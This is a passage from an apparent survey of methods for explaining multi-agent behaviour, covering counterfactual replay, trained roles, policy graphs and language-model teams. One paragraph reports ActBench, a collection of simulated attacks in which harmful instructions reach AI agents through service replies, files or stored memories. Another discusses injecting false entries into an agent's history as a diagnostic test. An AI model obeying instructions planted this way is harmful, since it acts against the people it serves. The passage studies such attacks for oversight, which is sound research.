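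SAM acts alone and has no role, norms or fellow agents. No study appears to have tested organisational explanations on overseers, and Yan and colleagues had not tested their single-agent tool with users. An experiment could test organisational explanations by giving two groups the same runs of the house-building system. In some runs company E would start because its duty became active, and in others because its program lays floors on any prepared site. One group would receive explanations based only on the company's goals and plans, and the other would also receive the organisational events. The experimenters could then ask both groups why company E had started and whether it would also lay floors on the neighbour's plot.

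## Testing whether the stated cause made the difference

A company that starts work because its duty became active can leave the same log as one that lays floors on any prepared site, and an explanation built from that log would give the duty as the cause in both cases. An overseer can tell the two apart by running the system again without the duty, since only the company that acts on its duty will then stay idle.

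Collecting more logs doesn't necessarily help. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined records from ActBench, a collection of simulated attacks on AI agents. In each attack, a harmful instruction reaches the agent either in a reply from a service it uses or through local material, such as files and stored memories. Service replies were the route in 84.9% of the successful attacks and 84.6% of the tasks, which is about what one would expect if the route made no difference. After adjustment for the method of attack and the kind of unsafe behaviour, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service replies as for local material, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The records therefore don't show whether either route is more dangerous.

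### Replaying a run with one change

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected cause directly. The suspect may come from an explanation function or from a comparison of organisational states, and it can be a line in the agent's role description, a norm, a message or an entry in its history. The overseer then takes four steps:

1. Restore a saved state of the system from just before the behaviour.
2. Continue the run several times without changing anything.
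3. Restore the same state, change only the suspected cause, and continue the run equally often.
4. Compare how often the behaviour occurs.

The effect of a cause *c* on a behaviour *b* is the difference between the two rates:

effect(*c*) = P(*b* | state restored, *c* unchanged) − P(*b* | state restored, *c* altered)

The unchanged replays are necessary because a language-model agent may respond differently to identical input. If the overseer altered the cause and ran the system only once, a different result could be due to chance.

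Consider an invented example. A language-model agent looks after the sales figures for a team of agents and used to send them to any colleague that asked. On Monday it refuses. Two things happened over the weekend: the designer rewrote the agent's role from "team analyst" to "data controller", and another agent sent it the message "Please be careful with customer data." The overseer restores the state from just before a colleague's request and runs 20 replays under each of three conditions:

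| Condition | Replays in which the agent shares | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| Old role restored | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Message removed | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8% to 42% |

Restoring the old role raises the rate of sharing by 75 percentage points, so the new role made a large difference. Removing the message raises it by only 5 points, or one replay, so the message was not the main reason for the refusals. It may still have had some effect, because with 20 replays per condition even a true effect of 20 points could produce this result.

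To find out which part of the new role matters, the overseer could restore one sentence of the old description at a time. They should also try a rewrite of the same length that has nothing to do with data, in case any change to the instructions would alter the agent's behaviour. If the agent had answered the message with "Understood, I will share less", the overseer would have to remove both the message and the answer from the agent's history, because the answer alone could have the same effect.

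Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a claim about how an agent's history caused its behaviour should rest on such an experiment or on a method validated against experiments. Few studies seem to include such an experiment. Two language-model coders reviewed summaries of 41 papers on agent failures from Pakhomov and Nijkamp's reading list. One coder found one paper in which researchers restored a running state and continued the same agent from it, and the other found three. These numbers are rough because the coders had only summaries.

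### When either of two causes is enough

Suppose the experiment had gone differently, and the overseer had also tried changing the role and the message together:

| | Message present | Message removed |
|---|---|---|
| **New role** | shares in 3 of 20 | shares in 4 of 20 |
| **Old role** | shares in 3 of 20 | shares in 18 of 20 |

An overseer who tried only one change at a time would conclude that neither the role nor the message mattered. In fact each was enough on its own to make the agent refuse. This is called overdetermination, and we can write it as

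refuses = new role ∨ message

The effects of single changes can also add up to more than the total effect. If the agent refuses only when it has both the new role and the message, undoing either one restores the sharing. Each change then appears to account for the full 75 points, for a sum of 150. An overseer therefore can't treat the effects of single changes as shares of the blame.

The number of combinations to test doubles with each added cause. Ten suspected causes have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so replaying each combination 20 times would take 20,480 runs. A faster method is to undo all ten changes at once and then restore each one alone. Including the original combination, with nothing undone, this takes 12 combinations and 240 runs. It finds every cause that is sufficient by itself, but misses those that work only in combination. An explicit organisational specification can shorten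 the list of suspected causes. In the house-building scenario, only one of the seven conditions for company E's duty changed overnight, so the overseer can begin with that one.

A cause may also seem unimportant because another agent makes up for its absence. Suppose the overseer blocks the signal about company E's duty, but Giacomo's agent notices that the company is idle and reminds it, and the company starts an hour late. If the overseer checks only whether the company laid the floors that day, the signal will appear to have had no effect.

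### Effects that pass through other agents

When other agents can react to the change, a replay measures the agent's direct response together with everything the others do as a result. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2023) presents a way to isolate the part of an effect that passes through a chosen agent, but it studies effects on an outcome, such as a patient's recovery, rather than on another agent's behaviour.

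One example uses a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round an AI agent recommends a treatment, and a clinician either accepts it or overrides it with another. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient did not recover, but a simulation suggests that the patient would probably have recovered if the AI had recommended treatment E. Treatment E may be better for the patient, or the clinician might have rejected E and chosen something else that worked. In the second case, recommending E would have helped only because of how the clinician reacted.

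To separate these possibilities, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three versions of events:

- **The alternative run:** the AI recommends E, and both agents respond naturally from then on.
- **The actual run:** the AI recommends C, and everything happens as it did.
- **The combined run:** the AI repeats its actions from the actual run, but the clinician takes the actions from the alternative run.

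The clinician-specific effect is then

P(recovery in the combined run) − P(recovery in the actual run)

The second term is 0 here because the patient is known not to have recovered. If the clinician's changed actions would have saved the patient even with the AI's original recommendations, the effect is close to 1.

Triantafyllou and colleagues explain why a simpler test, which shows the clinician recommendation E but keeps the patient's treatment and the AI's later actions unchanged, can fail. A clinician might ignore the recommendations and take over whenever the patient is in a critical condition. Showing this clinician a different recommendation would have no effect. But if the patient had received E, their condition might have been different in the next round, and the clinician would have responded to that. The three-run definition includes this influence because it takes the clinician's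 actions from a run in which the patient's condition can also change.

Triantafyllou and colleagues took simulated runs in which treatment had failed and looked for single actions that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. They also varied how much the clinician trusted the AI, which affects how often the clinician overrides it. At a trust level of 0.6, which they consider high, nearly 40% of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. An overseer who saw only the large total effect might conclude that the AI had recommended a bad treatment, but in many of these cases a different response from the clinician would have been enough.

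The method needs an assumption about chance because nobody can observe how a patient would have responded to a treatment they never received, and the same records are compatible with several answers. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a particular assumption about how random influences work is enough to determine a single answer. They deliberately used a wrong version of this assumption in a second simulation, in which six agents move through a network, and the estimates were sometimes much less accurate.

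*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) extends this work by dividing an action's total effect into a part that passes through the agents' later actions and a part that passes through the state of the environment. It then divides the first part among the individual agents.

An overseer can apply a simple version of this idea to the agent that refused to share its data. The agent's first reply to the colleague's request comes before any other agent has reacted, so any difference in that reply comes directly from the restored role. Over a longer replay, the agent might share more partly because its colleagues become friendlier and ask more often. The overseer could prevent this by replaying the colleagues' recorded messages instead of letting the colleagues respond afresh. But those messages may no longer make sense. For example, a complaint about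 a refusal will confuse an agent that has just sent the data.

### Changing what an agent remembers

Agents often act on a long record of earlier events, so a change in behaviour may depend on something that happened many steps earlier. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four ways to alter this record. The questions in the table come from the invented data-sharing example.

| Alteration | What the overseer does | Question it could answer |
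|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Corrects the errors in the record or substitutes an error-free one | Does the agent refuse because an earlier transfer failed? |
| Provenance swap | Keeps the words but attributes them to a different source | Would the warning have had the same effect if it came from the user? |
| Placebo or synthetic history | Replaces entries with neutral or idealised ones of the same length | Does the content of the history matter, or only its length? |
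| Counterfactual injection | Inserts an error, an outdated value or a summary that was not there | Would a made-up complaint about a leak stop an agent that still shares? |

Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which Chen and colleagues put the same wrong claims into a model's own reasoning or attributed them to a user, a tool or a memory. The models explicitly corrected claims from outside sources 23 to 93 percentage points more often than claims in their own reasoning. This gives an overseer of a multi-agent system a reason to test whether a message's sender, as well as its content, affected an agent's behaviour.

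Changing an agent's history but not its environment measures only the effect of what the agent reads. Suppose an agent deleted a file by mistake and the overseer removes the deletion from its history. The file is still missing, so the agent faces a situation that could not have occurred in a real run. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the overseer has to start the replay before the deletion. The environment can matter as much as the history. In ChainSWE, another study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, coding agents worked through a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they received correct code before each one, but 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier work.

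In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used synthetic histories to find out why language-model agents stopped cooperating. Two or three copies of a model played a repeated game for up to 500 rounds. In each round a player could gain by acting selfishly, but all the players would do better over time by cooperating. Liu and colleagues varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from 0 to 80. Seeing more rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four games.

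One explanation is that the models handle long inputs badly. Another is that the long record contains many selfish moves, which discourage the models from cooperating. To separate these explanations, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds in one two-player game, the Trust Game, but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The last two columns of the table compare the real record with the altered one. The column for two real rounds comes from their main experiment.

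| Model | Cooperation with 2 real rounds | With 80 real rounds | With 78 invented and 2 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% |

The record was the same length in the last two columns, so the difference between them shows that its content mattered, though much less for Mistral-7B than for the other models. However, every model also cooperated more with the invented rounds than with only two real rounds. The invented rounds therefore not only removed the selfish moves but also gave the agents a long record of success, which may have encouraged them to cooperate even if the original decline had another cause as well.

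A second test supports the view that selfish moves in the record reduce cooperation, at least in some models. Liu and colleagues used a different game, the Traveler's Dilemma, to compare invented histories of pure cooperation with ones that mixed fully cooperative and fully selfish rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 41.8% of its moves after the cooperative history and 3.1% after the mixed one. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 52.4% to 28.8%. The two Llama models cooperated almost all the time in both cases.

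Liu and colleagues ran each game from the beginning with altered histories that both players saw, rather than restoring a saved state. When the invented rounds led one player to cooperate, this gave the other a further reason to cooperate. The results therefore combine each player's direct response to the altered histories with the effect of its partner's behaviour.

In another of their experiments, a copy of Llama-4-Scout-17B that could see two past rounds cooperated in about 45% of its moves when its partner had the same short memory, but in 32.3% when the partner could see 80 rounds. An overseer who examined only the short-memory agent would find no change in its instructions or memory length, because the cause was the partner's longer memory, which affected the agent through the partner's moves. All the models were openly available and most were fairly small, so more capable ones may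 react differently to a bad history.

### Checking that the replay matches the original

These tests depend on a restored system behaving as the original would have. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this in a simulated environment where an agent uses tools that sometimes fail at random. They saved the system in 24 different states and compared digital fingerprints to make sure each restored copy was identical to its saved state. They then continued the original and the copies with the same fixed program in place of a language model.

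Even so, many copies diverged from the original run:

| What they restored | States that diverged when 5% of tool calls failed | When 20% failed |
|---|---|---|
| The saved state | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The saved state and the position in the random sequence | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A computer typically takes its random numbers from a sequence determined by a starting value, the seed. The original and the copies had the same seed, but the original had already used some of the numbers by the time Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved it. The copies started from the beginning of the sequence, so their tools failed at different moments from the original's. When the copies started from the position the original had reached when it was saved, all of them matched it.

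An overseer has to compare an unaltered replay with the original run step by step, because comparing the copies with one another or comparing only final results would have missed the problem. Five copies of each state agreed in all 24 cases because they all made the same mistake. The program also always received the same final grade as the original, since it kept retrying failed calls. No language model took part in this test, so it doesn't show how much differences between a replay and the original would change a model's decisions.

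Many overseers can't reproduce a run exactly because they use a model on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three requests to such a model with the same seed and got four pairs of answers they could compare. None of the pairs matched, although all 34 repeated calls matched on a system they controlled. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates why an overseer of a hosted model may have to compare rates over many replays instead of individual runs.

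The unchanged condition in the data-sharing example is also a partial check of this kind. The agent refused on Monday and again in 17 of the 20 unchanged replays. If it had shared in most of them, the overseer should have suspected that the saved state was missing something, such as a memory file, and the result for the old role would have been hard to trust.

### Letting a language model choose the tests

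An overseer may not know which causes to test. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, let a language model decide. Their system, AXIS, receives a question such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" together with a record of the traffic. The language model can then put four kinds of query to a driving simulator:

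- **Add:** put another vehicle on the road.
- **Remove:** run the scene from the start without a certain vehicle.
- **What if:** make a vehicle do something else at a certain time.
- **What:** look up what a vehicle was doing at a certain time.

The simulator returns the result as text, and the model writes a provisional explanation before choosing its next query. The model can stop when it has enough information, and must stop after ten rounds. In one example, vehicle 0 changes lanes, but stays in its lane when the model removes vehicle 1. Another query shows that vehicle 1 was moving into vehicle 0's lane. The final explanation is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 would have slowed it down.

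Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. For comparison, each model also explained the scenarios without the simulator. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, rated the correctness of the explanations from 1 to 5, using the researchers' own explanations as a reference. It also predicted the vehicle's goal and next action from each explanation.

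| Model | Correctness without → with AXIS | Goal predicted correctly | Next action predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models and goal prediction accuracy rose for four, but action prediction accuracy fell for three. With no explanation, the judge predicted the goal correctly 56% of the time. Its accuracy was lower than this with explanations from four of the five models when they had no simulator, and higher with explanations from four of the five when they used AXIS.

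No people rated the explanations, and some of the gains may come from how Gyevnár and colleagues selected them. AXIS produces an explanation in every round, and the results use the one that Claude 3.5 itself scored highest for correctness and preference combined, while the models without the simulator had only one attempt. Several of the gains in correctness are also about as large as the statistical uncertainty in the scores. The examples are more convincing. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrote that vehicle 1 had made room for vehicle 0 by moving ahead, but with AXIS it correctly wrote that vehicle 1 was in the way.

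AXIS tests only the causes that the language model proposes. In two scenarios, another vehicle drove irrationally, but the models seemed to treat every vehicle as following the rules and never tested a case in which one did not. In three other scenarios, a building or another obstacle hid a vehicle that mattered. The models allowed for hidden vehicles, but either failed to identify their influence or treated every other vehicle as hidden.

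In an organisation with written roles and norms, an overseer could give the model a list of every change in the organisational state and require it to test each one. For company E, the list would include the newly prepared site even if the model would not otherwise have tested it.

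## Trained agents: imposing roles and inferring them from behaviour

Company E's programmer wrote its plans, so an overseer can look up the plan behind each action. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no written plans. It begins by trying actions more or less at random and receives a numerical reward when things go well, and a training algorithm makes the rewarded actions more likely. The result is a policy, a function that gives an action for each observation:

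π: observations → actions

A trained agent's policy is usually a neural network, with no parts labelled as beliefs, goals or plans. A log can record what the agent observed and did, but it has no entry such as "goal adopted" that an explanation function could link to an action.

Agents that learn together may divide the work among themselves even when nobody assigns them roles. In a cooking task, for example, one may always fetch ingredients while another always serves. To explain such agents, researchers have tried imposing roles during training and inferring roles or intentions from behaviour afterwards.

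### Writing a role into the training

*An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) presents MOISE+MARL, a framework for both imposing roles on agents and inferring roles from their behaviour. It applies the roles and missions of Moise+ to agents that learn together from a shared reward. The designer writes rules for each role and goal, and software around the simulated environment enforces these rules at every step of training.

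One of their test environments is Overcooked-AI, a computer game in which agents cook and deliver soup. In the basic version an agent has six actions: it can move in four directions, stay where it is, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Suppose the designer makes one agent the server. The three kinds of rule could then look like this, with invented numbers:

- **Role action guide:** this lists the actions the role allows, given the agent's history and what it observes now. When the server holds soup and faces the service counter, the only allowed action is to interact, which delivers the soup.
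- **Role reward guide:** this deducts a penalty for an action outside the list. If the server walks away from the counter with the soup, the team loses 5 points.
- **Goal reward guide:** this adds a bonus when the agent's history contains a sequence typical of the goal. The team gains 10 points when the server has picked up soup and then delivered it.

The designer also sets the constraint hardness *h*, a number from 0 to 1. At each step, the software limits the agent to the role's actions with probability *h*, and lets it choose from all its actions otherwise. Suppose an untrained server at the counter picks at random among whatever actions it has. With a hardness of 0.8, it delivers the soup with probability

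0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/6 ≈ 0.83

With a hardness of 1 it always delivers, and with a hardness of 0 it delivers one time in six.

Goal bonuses also depend on whether the role obliges or only permits the agent to take the mission. The framework multiplies each bonus by

1 / (1 − *p* + ε)

where *p* is 1 for an obligation and 0 for a permission, and ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.1, the server's 10-point bonus becomes 100 points under an obligation and about 9 under a permission.

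A duty therefore affects a trained agent differently from the way it affects company E. On the morning company E's duty became active, the company received a signal and adopted a goal. The server's bonus changed its policy during training but no longer influences what it does once training is over, so an overseer who asks why the server delivered the soup today won't find the cause in today's log.

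The role action guide can be a present cause of an agent's behaviour if the software still enforces it during the run. How much it explains depends on how many actions it leaves open. If it allows only one of six actions, it fully explains what the agent did, but if it allows four, it explains only why the agent did not take the other two. To find out whether the server has learned its role or relies on the restriction, an overseer could lift the restriction, replay the run and check whether the server still delivers. Soulé and colleagues do not report such a test.

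### Inferring roles with TEMM

The second part of the framework, Trajectory-based Evaluation in MOISE+MARL (TEMM), works in the opposite direction. It takes the agents' trajectories, the sequences of observations and actions from many test runs, and looks for an organisation that would describe them. An agent might produce these three trajectories in Overcooked-AI:

| Run | What the agent does |
|---|---|
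| 1 | Fetches a dish, waits, takes soup, delivers it |
| 2 | Fetches a dish, takes soup, steps aside, delivers it |
| 3 | Fetches a dish, takes soup, delivers it |

All three contain the sequence "fetch a dish, take soup, deliver it", which an overseer would probably call the role of server. TEMM proceeds as follows:

1. **Roles:** it groups trajectories by the longest sequence they have in common. If one role's sequence also appears within another role's sequence, the first role inherits from the second.
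2. **Goals:** it combines what all the agents observe at a given moment into a joint observation. It then clusters the joint observations from successful runs to find paths that the team tends to follow, and picks out typical points on them as goals. One might be the moment when a pot is full and an agent is waiting with a dish.
3. **Missions:** it collects the goals that one or more agents achieve into sets.
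4. **Obligations and permissions:** if agents in a role pursue only one mission's goals during a period, TEMM records an obligation. If they may also pursue others, it records a permission.
5. **Organisational fit:** it measures how far the agents' actual behaviour is from the inferred roles and goals. The two results add up to the organisational fit, which is higher when the behaviour is closer.

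The fit score compares behaviour with the *inferred* organisation, so it measures how regular the behaviour is rather than whether the agents do what the designer wanted. If the chef and the server swapped jobs in every run, their fit could still be high. A separate consistency score, which compares the inferred organisation with the written one, should reveal the swap.

As in an emergent organisation, citing an inferred role as the cause of an action would be circular. The label can still help an overseer predict the agent's next action or notice that its latest trajectory doesn't fit the earlier ones.

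### Results in four environments

Soulé and colleagues tested the framework in four simulations. In Predator-Prey, several predators cooperate to catch prey. In Overcooked-AI, the roles are chef, assistant and server. In a warehouse simulation, transporters and inventory managers deliver goods where they are needed. In a cyber-defence simulation, agents protect a drone network from intruders. For each simulation, the researchers first trained agents without roles using several learning algorithms and kept the algorithm with the highest reward. They then used that algorithm to train new agents with a written specification, at a hardness of 1.

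| Environment | Fit without → with specification | Violations without → with | Consistency | Reward without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | 0.43 → 0.87 | 12.3% → 0% | 0.81 | 200.1 → 245.8 |
| Overcooked-AI | 0.48 → 0.91 | 7.1% → 0% | 0.89 | 348.2 → 391.2 |
| Warehouse | 0.50 → 0.90 | 7.8% → 0% | 0.88 | 257.4 → 307.1 |
| Cyber-defence | 0.45 → 0.83 | 12.2% → 0% | 0.76 | 162.4 → 188.9 |

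Fit rose by about 0.4 in every environment. The paper's text describes the first rise as 44%, but it is 44 percentage points, and the score roughly doubled. Rewards also rose despite the restrictions on the agents, perhaps because restrictions leave fewer bad policies to try. The paper doesn't state whether the reward totals include the goal bonuses, which only the agents with a specification could earn.

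Another comparison suggests that goals contributed more than roles. In three of the environments, Soulé and colleagues also trained agents with a version based on Agent-Group-Role, which has roles but no explicit goals. Roles alone raised fit by 0.10 to 0.13 over agents with no specification, and the full framework raised it by a further 0.29 to 0.33. In Overcooked-AI, roles alone raised the reward only from 348.2 to 348.9. This gives overseers a reason to record the goals the designer rewarded during training as well as each agent's role.

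### How far to trust the agreement

The fall in violations to zero is the least informative result, because at a hardness of 1 the software removes every forbidden action. An untrained agent choosing at random would also have had no violations.

Lower hardness settings would better test whether agents learn to comply. Soulé and colleagues report more violations at lower hardness. At a hardness of 0, they give rates of 7.1% for Overcooked-AI and 7.8% for the warehouse, the same as for agents with no specification. The penalty for leaving the role may have had no effect. However, the paper's text and formula disagree about whether the penalty has its full weight or none at this setting, so it may not have been active.

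The restrictions could also explain some of the rise in fit. If a role allows only one or two actions in most situations, agents in that role will follow similar trajectories whatever they have learned. Scoring random agents under the same restrictions would show how much of the rise occurs without learning.

The consistency scores are more interesting, because TEMM could have failed to recover the written roles. Soulé and colleagues take them as evidence of the framework's internal consistency, which is fair because MOISE+MARL defines roles and goals as patterns in trajectories and TEMM searches trajectories for such patterns. The researchers also tuned the clustering by hand, and they recommend that users inspect the results and remove roles or goals that look like noise. A user who already knows the written roles could easily keep the clusters that match them. To guard against this, someone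 who has not seen the specification could do the tuning.

Soulé and colleagues acknowledge that they introduced a further bias by writing specifications that cover every observation the agents could make. A written role for a real system will have gaps, and an overseer often needs an agent's behaviour in those gaps explained. The researchers watched agents in environments they could display, such as Predator-Prey, and judged that the agents' behaviour matched their roles. But they did not ask anyone else to use the inferred roles to explain or predict what an agent did, so the experiments measure how regular the behaviour is and not how well people understand it.

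### No agent changed role during a run

In the framework, each agent keeps one role throughout a run. Soulé and colleagues list roles that change during training as future work. Their experiments therefore compare agents trained with roles to agents trained without them, not the same agent before and after a change of role.

Such a change would be hard to add to the present design because, in the formal model, a policy receives observations but not the agent's role. If the designer made the server a chef mid-run, the new action guide would take effect at once, but the agent would still be using the policy it learned as server. It would have to choose among cooking actions it had hardly practised. An overseer would see its behaviour change, but couldn't tell how much of the change came from the new role and how much from the lack of practice. A fairer test would train each agent in both roles,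 with the current role included in its observations, and then switch roles halfway through a run.

The group has since moved towards practical systems. *Streamlining Resilient Kubernetes Autoscaling with Multi-Agent Systems* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) applies roles and missions to Kubernetes, software that runs online services on clusters of servers. In a simulation of the cluster, agents learn when to add or remove copies of a service. Different agents deal with different problems, such as bottlenecks, crashes and attacks that flood a service with requests. The trained agents kept services running better than three earlier systems did, but this result does not show that their behaviour can be explained well.

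In the Kubernetes design, an agent's behaviour can also change because the software keeps collecting data from the real cluster and can use it to update the agents' policies. If an agent reacts differently to a traffic peak on Tuesday than it did on Monday, it may have the same role but a new policy. The overseer therefore needs a record of which version of the policy the agent was using, just as they need the version of the organisational specification.

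*Assisting Multi-Agent System Design with MOISE+ and MARL* turns the approach into a general design method and describes the resulting systems as explainable. LCIS's *PhD Defence “On the Organisation of a Multi-Agent Cyberdefense System”* (2025), a French laboratory's summary of Soulé's doctoral thesis, lists applications to a drone swarm, a company's computer network and a set of online services. It reports improvements in resilience, adaptability and autonomy. The group's software guide, CybMASDE's *Introduction*, mentions "organizational adaptation" as part of a stage that follows the analysis of trained agents. That would let a designer revise roles between rounds of training, which differs from changing roles during a run.

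### Policy graphs

An overseer may be unable to access an agent's training or impose roles on it. The method in *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) needs only observations of what the agent does and what happens next. The paper also uses Overcooked-AI, with two agents making onion soup.

The overseer chooses a few statements that describe a situation, such as "the agent is holding soup" and "the pot is empty". Each combination of true and false statements is a state. A program then counts how often the agent takes each action in each state and how often each state follows. The result is a policy graph, in which the nodes are states and the links between them are labelled with these frequencies.

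The overseer next proposes desires that the agent might have. A desire consists of a set of states and an action that would fulfil it there, such as interacting with the service counter while holding soup. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define the agent's intention to fulfil desire *d* from state *s* as the probability that it will do so:

*I_d*(*s*) = sum over all paths from *s* to a state where *d* can be fulfilled of P(path) × P(fulfilling action at the end)

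Here is an invented example, which assumes for simplicity that an agent that leaves the path never returns to it:

| State | Probability of the next step | Intention to deliver soup |
|---|---|---|
| At the counter with soup | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Carrying soup | 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86 |
| Holding a dish beside a full pot | 0.60 | 0.60 × 0.86 ≈ 0.51 |

The overseer sets a commitment threshold, the lowest probability at which they will call something an intention. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent intends to deliver soup in all three states, but with a threshold of 0.8, it has that intention only once it has the soup. A low threshold lets the program explain more of the behaviour, but more of the explanations will be wrong because the agent does not follow through. If the overseer asks why the agent walked left while carrying soup, the program can answer by checking whether this step raised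 the probability of delivery.

A desire proposed to explain an agent's behaviour can turn out to be wrong, unlike a role imposed in training. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested three desires: delivering soup, putting the first onion into an empty pot, and adding an onion to a pot already in use. In a kitchen where a barrier separates the two agents, one agent often did the cooking tasks but never delivered soup. The pots and the counter are at different distances from the two sides of this kitchen, so agents gain by specialising, and the agent's behaviour may reflect a division of labour that developed in training. Another agent in the same kitchen never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of the three desires. The researchers call its behaviour unexplainable, but that applies only to the desires they tested, and the overseer could propose others after looking at what the agent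 does most of the time.

The choice of states also matters, because if the overseer leaves out something that influences the agent, such as where its partner is standing, the graph will mix together situations that the agent treats differently. *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) describes a check for this, which turns the graph into a new agent that acts on the recorded frequencies and compares its score in the game with the original agent's. A large gap means that the graph has missed something important. In earlier experiments with a simulated human partner, explanations became less reliable when the states lacked information that the agent needed to cooperate. An equal score is weaker evidence that the graph is complete, since two agents can do equally well for different reasons, but TEMM has no comparable test of its inferred roles.

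### Telling the agent's choice from its circumstances

An agent's intention score can fall even if its policy stays the same, because the score depends on both the agent's choices and their outcomes. In a shared kitchen, those outcomes depend partly on the other agent. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, points out that the score therefore combines how much an agent favours a goal with how achievable the goal is. To separate the two, Montese proposes a potential intention, the highest score the agent could reach if it chose every action to pursue that goal.

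With invented figures for an agent that is carrying soup, the two scores could distinguish these cases:

| Situation | Intention | Potential intention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| The partner now blocks the way to the counter | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| The agent now puts the soup down although the way is clear | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The intention falls equally in both cases of changed behaviour, but the potential intention falls only when the partner is in the way. The overseer can therefore use the potential intention to tell whether to examine the partner or the agent. This would require separate graphs from before and after the change, because a single graph would average the two periods. Each graph needs many observations.

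Montese's work, still in progress, uses driving rather than cooking as its example. A self-driving car intends to change lanes and stay safe, and brakes sharply when another car cuts in. Current policy graphs can attribute both intentions to the car, but they can't explain why safety took priority. Montese plans to infer such priorities from the choices an agent makes when its intentions conflict.

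If the agent puts the soup down although the way is clear, the scores do not show why. Its operator may have retrained it, or someone may have given it the role of chef. Gimenez-Abalos leaves norms and interaction between agents to future work, but an overseer with an organisational record could add the agent's current role to the statements that define a state. The graph would then have separate frequencies for the agent as server and as chef. If these differed in otherwise identical situations, the overseer would have good reason to suspect that the change of role caused the behaviour, and could test this by replaying the situation with the old role restored.

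## Language-model teams: whether written roles and full records help find the agent responsible

Agents built on language models seem easier to understand than an agent that has learned to deliver soup, whose reasons an overseer cannot read from its neural network. Language-model agents receive instructions in English, write to one another in English and often write out their reasoning before they act. A team might consist of an orchestrator that divides up the work, a searcher that looks things up on the web and a verifier that checks the results. When such a team fails, an overseer can read the whole conversation. Researchers disagree about how much the overseer also needs an explicit account of who was supposed to do what.

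### The argument for explicit structure

In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Virginia and Frank Dignum argue that conversation is not enough. They compare ten concepts from multi-agent research with current practice in language-model systems. Their table lists beliefs, desires and intentions as "not explicit" and communication as ad hoc. It lists norms, institutions and roles as "not modeled".

Unlike a BDI agent, a language model has no explicit goals and plans that an observer can look up, so the observer has to infer its intentions from its behaviour. Dignum and Dignum consider such inferences a poor basis for predicting what the model will do next. For example, an agent may book flights that let its user attend a whole conference, giving the user no warning that for the next conference it will book a flight home on the last morning because that ticket is on sale.

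Dignum and Dignum expect this to be worse in a team. A traditional agent that has no suitable action stops and asks the user, who can solve the problem at once. A language-model agent nearly always does something, and other agents then build on the result. The user may notice a problem only many steps later and then have to work out which actions to undo. Dignum and Dignum would therefore start from a traditional agent and use a language model only for the details of complex actions, with the traditional agent checking each result.

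Their paper presents examples rather than experiments, and "not modeled" is too strong for many current systems. Developers commonly give each agent in a team a name, a job and a set of tools, but they write the job in the agent's prompt rather than in an organisational specification.

### Flexibility, cost and readable reasoning

Dignum and Dignum concede that explicit models often lacked flexibility. Programmers had to add all the knowledge by hand, and an agent could not act when it lacked knowledge it needed. By contrast, a team of language models can attempt a request that nobody foresaw.

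Writing a specification also takes work, and a bad one can do harm. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of about 10,000 runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan. The study was about plans, but an outdated role description could also mislead an agent and any overseer who relied on it. Dignum and Dignum point out that language model fees can quickly reach a few hundred dollars a month.

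For explanation, the most important reply is that the reasoning is readable. If the verifier writes "This price is from the official site, so I accept it", the overseer seems to have the reason already. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this view. In the study, six language models explained what had gone wrong in failed runs, and a judge model compared their explanations with those of human experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 8 out of 10. This suggests that a model can write a sensible diagnosis from a log, but it does not show that the failing agent's own words gave its real reasons.

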